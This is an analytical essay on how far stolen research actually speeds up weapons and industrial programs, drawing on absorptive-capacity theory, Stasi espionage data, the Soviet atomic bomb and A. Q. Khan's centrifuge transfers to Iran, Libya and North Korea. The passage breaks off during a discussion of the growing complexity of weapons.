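# Whether stolen research helps Russian, Iranian and North Korean programs that lack the capacity to absorb it

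## What does a program need before stolen research is of use?

States steal research to save time. A government that wants a vaccine, a missile or a jet engine can take someone else's results instead of paying its own scientists to work through every step. The Soviet Union ran industrial spies throughout its existence, and Western governments have since accused hackers working for Russia, Iran and North Korea of targeting vaccine laboratories and arms makers. Artificial intelligence is a newer target, from which a thief may get research methods or a finished model, which is a file of numbers that a computer can run.

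A state that steals a complete set of documents for a machine may still be unable to build it. China struggled for nearly three decades to produce its own version of a British jet engine, the Rolls-Royce Spey Mk 202, even though it had a license to build it. According to *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019), the Xian Aero-Engine Company signed the license deal in 1975, acquired lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short training. The company planned to assemble ten engines, four from its own parts and the rest from British kits, and then to copy the design by itself. The copying failed, and China did not certify its own version until 2003. The engine had already been close to the end of its service life when the talks began.

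Rolls-Royce's advisers thought ten engines were far too few to teach anyone series production. The Chinese side also kept the advisers out of the factory and went to their hotels to ask them questions. Cheung and colleagues also blame thin funding, political upheaval and a shortage of experienced engineers, so the Spey case cannot show the effect of any one cause. Still, someone who had stolen only the drawings would have started with much less than Xian had.

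### Absorptive capacity

Xian lacked what researchers who study innovation call absorptive capacity, the ability of an organization or state to recognize useful outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) set out the idea for companies and argued that a company's ability depends largely on what it already knows about related subjects.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that people learn new material by connecting it to what they already know, so those who know more learn faster. In one experiment they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students for whom LISP was the first. An organization learns in a similar way, but its members also have to pass knowledge to one another. It may rely on a "gatekeeper", a person who follows outside work and explains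 it in terms that colleagues can use. But even a brilliant gatekeeper is of little help if the colleagues lack the background to understand the explanation, and somebody also has to know who could use each piece of information.

Companies acquire most of this as a by-product of doing their own research and running their own production lines. Cohen and Levinthal add that a company that neglects a field early may be shut out of it later, because each round of learning builds on the one before. Applied to espionage, the argument implies that the programs far behind, which have the strongest reason to steal, are the least able to use what they get.

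Applying absorptive capacity to states as well as companies is an analogy, and governments can do things that companies can't, such as fund a failing project for decades or recruit the experts they lack from abroad. China recruited hundreds of Russian defense scientists and engineers, mostly in the 1990s, when the Soviet collapse had left many of them without secure work. Cheung (2014), in *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Research, Development*, divides the concept in two when he applies it to a state. Potential absorptive capacity is the ability to find and understand outside knowledge, while realized absorptive capacity is the ability to combine it with existing work and turn out a product. Cheung and colleagues later wrote that China between the 1950s and the 1990s was good at finding and understanding foreign technology but poor at making anything from it.

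### What written instructions leave out

Hackers can copy codified knowledge, which is knowledge recorded in forms such as drawings, protocols, data and code. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people gain through practice or personal contact and that documents do not fully convey. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) distinguishes a lack of tacit knowledge from a lack of the right equipment or specimens. Equipment is one of a program's complementary assets, which are the things it needs besides knowledge, such as factories, materials, instruments, suppliers and test sites. A program can lack codified knowledge, tacit knowledge or complementary assets while having plenty of the other two, and the remedies differ. It may be able to buy a machine tool within months, but an experienced operator takes years to train.

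The best-known evidence on tacit knowledge comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of laboratories building a new type of laser. Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when no one else had got much beyond half that pressure. The equipment for this "transversely excited atmospheric" (TEA) laser cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built one before could assemble the simplest version in a few days. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and then of five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had all visited or telephoned a place that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one.

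Collins described one of the traps decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser's circuit diagram was correct but didn't show where to put the parts, so a physicist working from it would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there up to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high for the laser to fire. A physicist who had visited a working laser would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and would have built the same frame.

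Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory with a working laser passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One group found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail. Both were completely successful. Collins reckoned that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

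Part of the gap came from secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that the work was done, but never enough to let anyone else do it. A thief gets around that by taking the internal files. But much of the missing knowledge was not written down anywhere, because the builders themselves did not know which features of their device mattered. One of them admitted to holding four theories of how it worked that contradicted each other. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built a laser. An intelligence officer with stolen documents is in much the same position.

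Collins himself thought the laser was probably an unusually good case for his thesis, because the field was new and nobody had learned its techniques as a student. He did not rule out that a laboratory might reinvent the device unaided, and a British defense laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more complicated version. Later articles also gave more detail. One included scale drawings and lists of part numbers, although an American group that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right. Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) called the significance of tacit knowledge moot. It concerned a long dispute over a Moscow measurement of sapphire that American and British laboratories could not reproduce. A Glasgow group eventually did so after exchanging visits with the Moscow team.

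A lack of tacit knowledge seems to delay a task but seldom make it impossible. Engineers working from stolen research usually lack an important advantage that the British physicists had, the ability to phone and ask questions.

### From the theft to the finished product

*From Exploitation to Innovation* (Lindsay and Cheung, 2015) treats espionage as the first step in a chain. After a state acquires data, its institutions must absorb them, and someone must then apply them well enough to compete. Waste at any step can cancel out the value of the stolen data.

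Even a successful break-in can miss useful research if the collectors don't know what to look for. In China, research organizations are supposed to supply the technical wish lists. Cheung thinks these requests probably go up through separate chains of command, though outsiders know little about the process. A hacker at the far end of the chain may be unable to tell a decisive test report from an abandoned draft, and the easiest response is to take everything. The volume of data then becomes a problem. Lindsay (2015), in *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, argued that China struggled to turn even lawfully obtained foreign data into an advantage, "let alone make sense of petabytes of stolen data."

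Somebody then has to sort the material, translate it and get it to the people who can use it. China has a network for this work, with around 400 centers and 50,000 staff by a 2006 count. The network deals overwhelmingly in open sources, and Cheung expects that only its military branch sees what the intelligence services collect. A smaller state has to do the same kinds of work with fewer people. Translating the text is easier than the gatekeeper's job, which takes a person who understands both the foreign document and the local project.

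Spies restrict who may read stolen research to protect their sources, so the engineer who would spot the one useful page may never see it. If he does see it, he may get only an extract without its context and have no way to ask what an odd number refers to. Lindsay names this compartmentalization, together with information overload, as an underrated obstacle to absorbing stolen intellectual property.

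The material may also be wrong. Some of Collins's physicists said that the early laser articles would have misled a builder more than they helped him, though the scientists who published them were only protecting their claim to be first. A company or ministry that suspects a break-in can also leave false files for the thief to find. Once the thief knows that this happens, he has to check the true files too. Accurate material may still be old, like the Spey, and a program can spend years copying something its owner is about to retire.

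Applying stolen research also requires complementary assets, such as precision manufacturing. In 2014, Cheung identified underdeveloped precision manufacturing as a major bottleneck for the Chinese defense industry. For China's C919 airliner, Chinese firms mainly built the fuselage and other less advanced parts, while Western companies supplied the engines and avionics.

These sources disagree about how much stolen research ends up being of use. Lindsay was skeptical in 2015, especially about the most sophisticated products, such as advanced fighter aircraft. Cheung, who wrote the chapter on the chain with him, was already crediting foreign technology and advanced imitation with helping key parts of China's defense industry catch up by one to two generations since the 1990s. In 2019 he and his colleagues ranked foreign technology, together with a growing ability to absorb it, as the biggest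 single cause of that industry's revival. Their evidence shows that a state can build absorptive capacity over a couple of decades. It is much weaker evidence about theft, because China was buying, licensing, hiring and stealing at the same time, and Cheung concedes that the value of the espionage is hard to gauge.

### How much time does a theft save?

The measure that matters is the counterfactual speed-up, or how much earlier a program finished than it would have without the stolen material. This figure is always an estimate, because nobody can observe when the program would have finished without the theft. The speed-up also depends on how the steps of a project fit together, as a hypothetical example shows.

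Suppose a program needs 12 months to design a product and 30 months to build the factory. Stolen documents save 8 months of design work, but checking them takes 2, so the design now takes 6 months. If the builders have to wait for the finished design, the theft shortens the project from 42 months to 36. If they can start at the same time as the designers, the project takes 30 months with or without the theft, because the factory takes longer than the design.

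Suppose the design takes D months and the factory takes F, and the theft saves s months of design but adds c months of checking. The speed-up is s − c when the steps run in sequence. When they run side by side, it is max(D, F) − max(D − s + c, F), which is zero whenever the factory takes longer than the design, with or without the theft. In that case, notes on pouring concrete that took one month off the factory would speed up the program more than the entire stolen design. The sequence of steps that sets the finishing date is called the critical path, and saving time elsewhere does not bring that date forward. If c is larger than s, because the documents are false or the engineers cannot understand them, a program that runs the steps in sequence finishes later than if it had stolen nothing.

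Estimates of the benefit of stolen research rarely consider what else a program needs in order to use it. In 1985 the CIA judged, partly from classified Soviet documents, that stolen Western technology could shorten the Soviet weapons research and development cycle by up to two years for projects at an advanced stage and by as much as five for those at an earlier one. Cheung and colleagues quote the assessment without disputing it. But the figures are upper limits, and they cover only research and development. Whether a weapon reached the troops sooner would depend on what else the factory needed to produce it.

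Stolen research can help a program even if it never copies a design. The same CIA assessment concluded that theft let the Soviet Union spend less on weapons research and move the resources to other military projects, which is a gain even if no single project finished sooner. Stolen records of failed experiments can help a program avoid dead ends. They may be easier to use than a design, since dropping an approach takes less skill than making one work.

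Simply knowing that something works is also useful. The inventors of the TEA laser went ahead despite assurances that the principle could not work. Most British physicists then learned of their success from a short note in *New Scientist* that was no use as instructions, yet within eighteen months seven British laboratories had built or were building their own. Espionage can provide the same reassurance when the owner publishes nothing, as it did for the Soviet bomb program. Finally, a military may learn from a rival's test data where the rival's radar or missile is weak. Changing tactics or jamming equipment in response takes far less industry than copying the weapon.

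### Five questions for any case

Anyone who claims that espionage sped up a program has to answer five questions, and usually needs different evidence for each.

Investigators can often tell from network logs, court cases or defectors' accounts whether any material was taken. Much of the public record concerns attempts, though, and a hacker who reads an employee's email may not have reached the research.

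The stolen material has to reach the program's engineers. This is usually the hardest thing to establish, because the proof is in the thief's own archives. Without that proof, we can't rule out that an analyst filed the material and never passed it on.

A copied mistake in a product, or an odd design choice that makes sense only in the original, is strong evidence that the program used stolen research. General resemblance is weak evidence, since engineers who face the same physics and read the same journals often arrive at similar shapes. A lack of resemblance does not rule out use, because a program that learned only what to avoid would leave no mark on the product.

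To assess whether stolen research changed when a program finished, an analyst can compare the finishing date with the program's earlier schedule, its pace before the theft, or similar programs elsewhere. None of these is a true control. Better evidence exists only in rare cases such as East German industrial espionage, where surviving files allow comparisons across many industries.

The program may have achieved the result in other ways, such as buying the technology, hiring foreigners who knew it, getting help from an ally, reading the open literature or doing the work itself. The last of these tends to get too little weight. The absorptive capacity that helps a program use stolen research also makes it more likely to have succeeded without it.

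## Do states that steal research gain from it on average?

East Germany is probably the only state whose spies left records complete enough for economists to measure what stolen research was worth to it. Its foreign intelligence service, a branch of the Stasi, kept an electronic index of the scientific and technical material that its informants sent home from the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compared the flow of this material from 1970 to 1989 with the productivity of East and West German industry. It concluded that East Germany gained from the material, most of all in sectors that were already close to West Germany's level.

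### The Stasi's records

The index lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. A typical informant supplied four, while one codenamed Froebel, at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344. According to an earlier version of the study, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), Stasi evaluators recorded each item's date, source and a few keywords, then passed it to state companies or research institutes that might want it.

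Companies also placed orders with the Stasi. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and the Stasi numbered his application. Informants delivered chip technology in 1988, and the files list several items as partly filling the order. The Stasi also ran a branch office at Carl Zeiss Jena. These files leave little doubt that stolen material reached the engineers.

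Glitz and Meyersson matched items to industries by assigning as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 sectors, such as chemicals or machine building. They counted an item toward every sector its keywords matched. This let them classify about 80 percent of the items, two-thirds of which concerned computers, office machines and electronics. Because the method is crude, they also tried others. The estimated benefit rose when they split each item among its sectors. It barely changed when they used a machine-learning program to sort the items, although the program put only 71 percent of its test items in the right sector.

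### How much East Germany gained

Glitz and Meyersson asked whether a sector caught up faster after it had received more stolen information. Their measure was total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. Let g be the natural logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity in the same sector. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

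change in g over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the past three years ÷ output) + η × (difference in patenting) − θ × g + sector effect + year effect + error

A negative ρ means that more stolen information was associated with a narrower gap later. The sector effect removes any steady trend specific to one industry, and the year effect removes changes that affected all East German or all West German sectors alike. Patent applications serve as a proxy for ordinary research. The θ term accounts for the tendency of laggards to catch up whether or not they steal.

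The journal article's main estimate is that one standard deviation more information narrowed the log productivity gap with West Germany by 7.3 percentage points. The same estimate appears in *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022), from ITIF, an American technology think tank. In the 2017 version of the article, the figure is 6.9. A standard deviation, a common measure of how widely a quantity varies, was about 1.4 items per million euros of output here. Since the average was about 1.5 items, the estimate in effect compares an average sector with one that received nearly twice as much information. Three years later, the second sector's productivity would be some 7 or 8 percent higher relative to West Germany's.

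The other headline figure is that, without espionage over the whole period, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. In the 2017 version, East German industrial productivity in 1989 was about 35 percent of West Germany's, so a 13.3 percent fall would have left it at about 30 percent. The simulation in that version implied a fall of only about 6 percent. The estimated overall gain therefore depends on modeling choices, and neither version measures how many months espionage saved on any particular project.

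A correlation of this kind can understate or overstate the benefit of stealing research. If West German companies were inventing more, informants had more to steal just when the gap was widening, which would hide part of the benefit. The Stasi may also have sent informants to industries that it expected to catch up anyway, which would make the benefit look larger than it was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used instrumental variables, sources of variation in the flow of information that should not affect productivity in any other way.

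Their first instrument relied on informants who were already reporting in 1970. They predicted how much information each sector would receive later by holding each informant's share of the reports, and the mix of sectors he reported on, at the 1970 level. Most informants had technical careers in particular companies and could not easily switch industries, so the Stasi's later changes of priority should not affect the prediction.

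The second instrument relied on informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired, lost their jobs or feared exposure. When a productive informant left, his sector received less information for reasons usually unrelated to East German plans.

In the 2017 version, the ordinary estimate of ρ was −0.049. The instrument based on old informants gave −0.066 and the one based on departures gave −0.121, but neither is statistically significantly different from the ordinary estimate. The −0.121 estimate could overstate the effect if West German counterintelligence caught more spies in the industries that were advancing fastest, but Glitz and Meyersson found no sign that it did.

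They also looked at the productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, none of which received the Stasi's material. East German espionage did not significantly narrow any of these gaps. That makes the main result less likely to come from a peculiarity of West German industry.

### Which sectors and which items mattered

The gains differed widely between sectors. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) divided their observations into four equal groups by how far East Germany lagged behind West Germany at the start of each period. In the group with the smallest lag, one extra item per million euros of output narrowed the log gap by 0.388. The effect fell to 0.128 in the second group, 0.065 in the third and 0.032 in the fourth, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier studies of ordinary research spending had instead found higher returns further from the frontier.

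Glitz and Meyersson attribute the larger gains in sectors closer to West Germany's level to absorptive capacity, since engineers there were presumably better able to use Western technology. But they did not measure the engineers' skills, and the pace of technological change could explain the result instead. The sectors closest to West Germany's level were food and tobacco, petroleum refining, and utilities, where technology may have changed slowly enough for a stolen process to stay useful for years. Both explanations imply that a program far behind in a fast-moving field would gain little from stolen research.

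Electronics was such a field. It attracted by far the most espionage, yet West Germany's lead in productivity grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989. In the 2017 simulation, the lead would have reached 562 percent without espionage, which would mean that theft kept the gap from growing much wider. But the simulation assumed that an item was worth the same in every sector. If items were worth less in backward sectors, as the comparison of the four groups indicates, espionage helped electronics less than the simulation implies.

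East Germany managed to copy the IBM 360, the leading mainframe of the 1960s. But according to the historian Kristie Macrakis, quoted by OODA Loop, its progress through espionage stalled in the late 1970s and 1980s, when it turned to advanced computing and its own memory chip.

Most of the stolen material seems to have been of little use. Starting in 1980, the Stasi graded items for quality and rated only 2.8 percent of them "very valuable." The estimated effect of an item with this top grade was about seventy times the overall average. Items in the next two grades, about nine-tenths of the graded material, had no detectable effect.

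Items with low grades also appeared to help, which complicates the pattern. The Stasi graded only 40 percent of the material, and Glitz and Meyersson filled in many of the missing grades from the informant's average. The evaluators may also have given top marks to whatever East German factories could use at once, in which case the grades partly measure the factories' ability to use the material. Still, the journal article reports the same broad result, that relatively few high-quality items drove the gains. The number of files or gigabytes stolen is therefore a poor guide to what a thief gained.

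### The cost to East Germany's own research

East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 version of Glitz and Meyersson's paper, each extra item of information per million euros of output was associated with 0.115 fewer East German patent applications per million euros over the next three years. West German patenting did not change. Glitz and Meyersson conclude that espionage crowded out ordinary research, meaning that East Germany stole some of what it would otherwise have worked out for itself.

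Patents measure research imperfectly, since a laboratory that adapts someone else's design may do just as much work but have less to patent. If the fall in patents does reflect less research, the net gain from theft is smaller. In the 2017 simulation, East Germany would have done more of its own research without espionage, making up about a quarter of the productivity it lost by not spying.

The simulation does not account for the capacity to absorb stolen research, which a state may gradually lose if it replaces its own research with theft. Erik Meyersson told a reporter that espionage is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader."

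Macrakis argues that the Stasi's technical espionage ultimately failed because its secrecy clashed with the openness that science requires. Glitz and Meyersson call the program a success and estimate that it was worth about 4.6 billion euros in 1988. The service's last head put its yearly operating budget at only 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche marks. These judgments could both be right, since a country can raise productivity across ordinary factories and still fail with its most advanced chip.

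### Why the victim's loss is not the thief's gain

Most claims about the value of espionage start from the victim's losses. Kao and Tadepalli (2026) measure these losses for American firms in a draft paper, *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*. They collected 164 publicly known attempts since the mid-1990s from court records, government announcements, news reports and cybersecurity companies. In 126 of them, the thief delivered the information to someone who could benefit from it.

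Kao and Tadepalli compared targeted firms with others in the same narrow industry, before and after the espionage began. Within five years of a successful theft, the targeted firms' revenue and research spending had both fallen by roughly 40 percent relative to the other firms. Failed attempts had no such effect. In one failed attempt, a technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded trade secrets before leaving for a rival's Shanghai office, but the authorities arrested him before he could hand them over.

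The comparison with failed attempts is persuasive for revenue, because the difference between successful and failed attempts is statistically significant. The difference in research spending is not significant, so that finding is less certain. Kao and Tadepalli also concede that a firm with poor security might be both easier to rob and more likely to decline for other reasons. They can study only thefts that somebody detected and made public, which may differ a good deal from the rest.

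There was no sign that China gained export market share from the thefts. Ten years after a theft for China's benefit, American exports in the targeted industry were down by 40 percent. China's exports in that industry fell at first and later recovered, whereas they should have risen as American exports fell if the technology had simply moved from American to Chinese producers. Worldwide exports fell by about 10 percent.

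Kao and Tadepalli note that Chinese exports rose even in industries where the espionage had failed, so exports after successful theft should be compared with a rising trend, not a flat one. They argue that this makes the true effect of successful theft on Chinese exports look worse, if anything. But about a third of the product categories in the failed cases also appear in the successful ones, which makes the comparison less clear.

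Export figures would also not capture the gains of a Chinese company that used stolen technology to replace imports in its home market. Kao and Tadepalli could not check the suspect companies' financial accounts, because only 27 cases involved one with publicly traded shares. Their evidence therefore does not rule out a gain to China.

One of their cases shows how a victim can lose without the thief learning any technology. A manager at a Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave a Chinese competitor information about Orbit's pricing. The competitor used it to undercut Orbit, which took no engineering skill. When one company undercuts another, part of what the victim loses goes to customers as lower prices. If the victim then cuts its research, it also loses the products it would have developed, and nobody gains from that loss.

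East German productivity rose with espionage, but West German productivity did not measurably fall, probably because the two countries' companies seldom competed for the same customers. A weapons program that sells nothing abroad could likewise gain a great deal without reducing its victim's sales.

### How far the results apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea

East Germany had advantages that few other states that steal research have had. It shared a language and an industrial tradition with West Germany. An article on the study in The Diplomat says that no other espionage relationship matched East Germany's penetration of West German life, and that East Germany's economy could absorb West German technology more easily than the Soviet economy could absorb American technology. Many of the informants were engineers or had science degrees, so they could often tell which documents mattered,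 something hackers often cannot do.

The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists East Germany's planned economy, the Western trade embargo and changes in spying technology as reasons for caution. But it says the way stolen information affects productivity may not be very different today in countries with strong central governments, such as Russia and China.

Russia, Iran and North Korea also face trade restrictions, which give them a stronger reason to steal. The East German data do not show that restrictions make stolen information more useful. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by how far East German imports fell short of West Germany's, relative to output, and found that stolen information had similar effects in all four. They suggest that stolen know-how may work best alongside imported equipment, which would cancel out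 any advantage of stealing what a country cannot buy. But the embargo covered all of East Germany, so they could compare only degrees of restriction.

The East German study is also about ordinary industry. Glitz and Meyersson had no productivity figures for the health, military or aerospace sectors, so their analysis leaves out keywords from those fields. Yet people most often accuse Russia, Iran and North Korea of stealing research in those same fields. A vaccine or missile program may also depend on a few specialists and one scarce material, which an average across 16 industries cannot show.

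The American data apply even less well to these states. China benefited from about 80 percent of the incidents, which leaves at most 35 for all other countries. Kao and Tadepalli do not estimate the effects of Russian, Iranian or North Korean theft separately. China also has a far larger industrial base than any of the three.

The finding about closeness to the frontier is probably the most useful one for judging Russia, Iran and North Korea, because it concerns sectors rather than whole countries. A poor state that lags in most industries might still gain from theft in a field where its own engineers are nearly as advanced as the people it steals from.

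## How far have stolen designs carried nuclear and other weapons programs?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the United States. The bomb was a deliberate copy of an American design that spies had supplied. Soviet archives and decoded cables let historians trace the material from the American laboratories to the engineers who built from it, so there is no doubt that the design was stolen and used, but it is harder to say how much time it saved.

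### The Soviet copy of the American bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, and reported on it to Soviet intelligence. Ted Hall, an American physicist on the project, did the same after volunteering in 1944, aged 19. Each gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb. Other spies supplied plant designs from the American uranium enrichment site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee; reactor data from Canada; and a tiny sample of enriched uranium. In all, Moscow received about 10,000 pages of technical material.

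The Soviet scientists who received the stolen research could judge it. Two of them, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei occasionally split spontaneously. Soviet physics was close to the frontier, though Soviet industry was not. The East German industries that later gained most from espionage were also close to the frontier.

Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific head, began reading the stolen papers in 1943. Few of his colleagues knew about them, so he passed on what he learned as questions or as his own suggestions. The scientists then repeated the calculations and measurements, partly because Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the program, suspected that the Americans had planted false information. Having two sources for the design helped settle that doubt. The program's leaders also had reason to think they would be shot if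 the first test failed, so they probably checked the work carefully.

Some of the useful information was public. In August 1945, days after bombing Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. The report left out important details but showed the scale of the effort and hinted at which methods worked. The historian Michael Gordin describes it as a checklist of problems and a textbook for the thousands of engineers drafted into the Soviet program. Stolen papers filled some of its gaps. Any estimate of what the spies contributed therefore has to exclude what the Soviets could learn from the published report.

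David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. The second Soviet test, in September 1951, is some evidence for a date like that, because it used a Soviet design that was lighter and more powerful than the copy of an American bomb the Soviets had tested in 1949. The two years between the tests are only a rough guide to the time espionage saved. Having to finish the copy first delayed the designers' own version, but studying the American plans and learning from the 1949 test must have helped them.

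The Soviet program could not have finished much before 1949 in any case, because it did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until about two months before the test. The Western Allies had tried to buy up the world's good uranium ore, and the Soviet Union had to open mines and build a reactor and a chemical plant, much of it with prison labor. In 1945 Soviet search teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in defeated Germany. According to Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, Kurchatov estimated that this find brought the first production reactor forward by about a year. That is perhaps half as much time as espionage saved the program.

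The stolen plutonium design did save time on the critical path, though, because it gave the Soviet program confidence in the route that suited its poor ore. That ore was good enough for making plutonium, but enriching it for a uranium bomb would have been slower and more expensive. A design for the simpler uranium bomb would have been much less useful.

### Tacit knowledge in bomb design

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that documents alone do not preserve the tacit knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons. They drew on the history of how the weapons spread and on designers' recollections. If design work stopped and the old designers trained no successors, they argued, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented." A country that wanted them back would have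 to do something closer to reinventing than to copying. The Independent published the same argument, adding that reinvention would still be possible but much harder than people commonly suppose.

The United States later had a similar problem on a smaller scale when it needed to remake a material for refurbishing old warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. The work took ten years and more than $90 million. A thief with the same records would have been worse off, because the United States had made the material before, in the 1980s.

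The dates of the early bomb programs support MacKenzie and Spinardi less than they first seem to. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its start in 1942 with no existing bomb to copy, while the all-out Soviet program took four even though it had the design. But British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and came home with much of the tacit knowledge, and Britain still took nearly six years from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952. The Soviet Union had fewer people with first-hand experience but was faster, probably because it put far more labor and money into the work.

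Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a partial list of what a state needs to become a nuclear power: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a place to test, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. A stolen design would shorten only some of the work needed to put these in place.

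### Four countries with the same centrifuge designs

Most countries that enrich uranium now use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to separate its lighter and heavier forms. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of who made the parts. Pakistan built its enrichment program on both, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

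The four cases come close to a natural experiment because related designs reached very different countries, but the evidence is uneven. Much of the Iranian and Libyan record comes from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The main account of the transfer to North Korea is the memoir of Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, who had an interest in blaming Khan alone.

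| Country | When it got the designs | What came with them | First working enrichment | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | Khan himself and his knowledge of URENCO's suppliers | 1978, by Khan's account | Buying parts and materials abroad, then keeping the machines running |
| Iran | 1987, with more in the mid-1990s | A sample machine, parts for about 500 used ones, and meetings with the sellers | Laboratory tests in 1999; a small plant in 2006 | Poor parts and inexperienced staff, then diplomatic pressure |
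| Libya | From 1997 | 20 complete machines, parts for 200 more and, later, bomb documents | None before it gave up the program in 2003 | Too few engineers and too little industry |
| North Korea | Around the late 1990s | Nearly two dozen machines and coaching, according to Musharraf | Unknown; American visitors saw a plant in 2010 | Uncertain, but probably materials from abroad |

None of the four countries had only stolen designs. Pakistan came closest, but it also had the man who took them, and he had seen URENCO's machines and could read the Dutch and German paperwork. The other three bought hardware and advice, which is much more than a set of drawings, and a buyer can complain to the seller when something doesn't work.

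Pakistan needed about three years to enrich any uranium and several more to make enough for a bomb. It bought equipment in Europe when export controls were loose and many firms were willing to sell. Khan later said that China also gave Pakistan a bomb design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. Pakistan's success is therefore poor evidence of what the stolen designs could do by themselves.

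Iran had more time and money than Pakistan, yet it took 12 years to reach laboratory tests with uranium and 19 to run a small group of centrifuges at its Natanz plant. Iranian officials told the IAEA that many of the parts they had bought were of poor quality. Lack of skill does not explain the whole 19 years, because Iran also suspended enrichment for much of the period between 2003 and early 2006 while it negotiated with European governments.

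Libya tried to buy a complete enrichment plant and ordered parts for 10,000 of the more advanced centrifuges. It had nobody who could make the parts and few people who could run the plant. When it renounced the program in December 2003, much of the equipment was still in boxes.

### Can help slow a program down?

Alexander Montgomery, an American political scientist, argues in a chapter called *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that nuclear assistance sometimes impedes the program that receives it. Leaders who obtain a foreign design are tempted to expect quick results. Engineers who assemble foreign parts don't learn why the parts are shaped as they are, so they don't know what to do when one fails. The supplier may also be dishonest or disappear. Meanwhile, the state puts off training its own people. Libya fits this description closely, and Iran in the 1990s fits it fairly well.

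Pakistan and North Korea did get the bomb, however, and broader evidence also suggests that assistance helps. *Spreading Temptation* used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between 1950 and 2000 and found that states receiving peaceful nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced security threats. But a state that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian aid, which would produce some of the same pattern even if the aid were useless. Civilian agreements also often include years of training, which a stolen file doesn't provide.

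North Korea is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium from a reactor it had been running at Yongbyon since the 1980s. Khan's centrifuges gave it a second source of material, and by 2010 it was showing American visitors a hall that it said held 2,000 working centrifuges. By then it had spent decades training nuclear engineers, some of them in the Soviet Union. It evidently made good use of the designs, though outsiders cannot say how long its engineers would have needed to develop centrifuges by themselves.

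The dispute is partly about what to compare Iran's program with. It was slow compared with what a buyer of ready-made technology might expect. But to show that Khan's help slowed it down, one would have to show that Iran would have enriched uranium before 2006 without him. That seems unlikely, given how little experience Iran had with centrifuges in 1987. The argument hardly applies to Libya, which had almost no program to slow down. Montgomery's argument is more convincing as a warning that help can be wasted than as a general rule that it does harm.

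### Battleships and stealth fighters

The centrifuge designs Khan stole were 1970s technology. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying the most advanced weapons of the day has become much harder for states since the 19th century.

Gilli and Gilli start from the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 runs on 5.6 million. More parts mean more ways for parts to interfere with each other. Gilli and Gilli call this growth exponential, which overstates it. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a thousand times as many parts gives about a million times as many pairs, and in most pairs the two parts never affect each other. Even so, finding the pairs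 that matter now takes far more testing.

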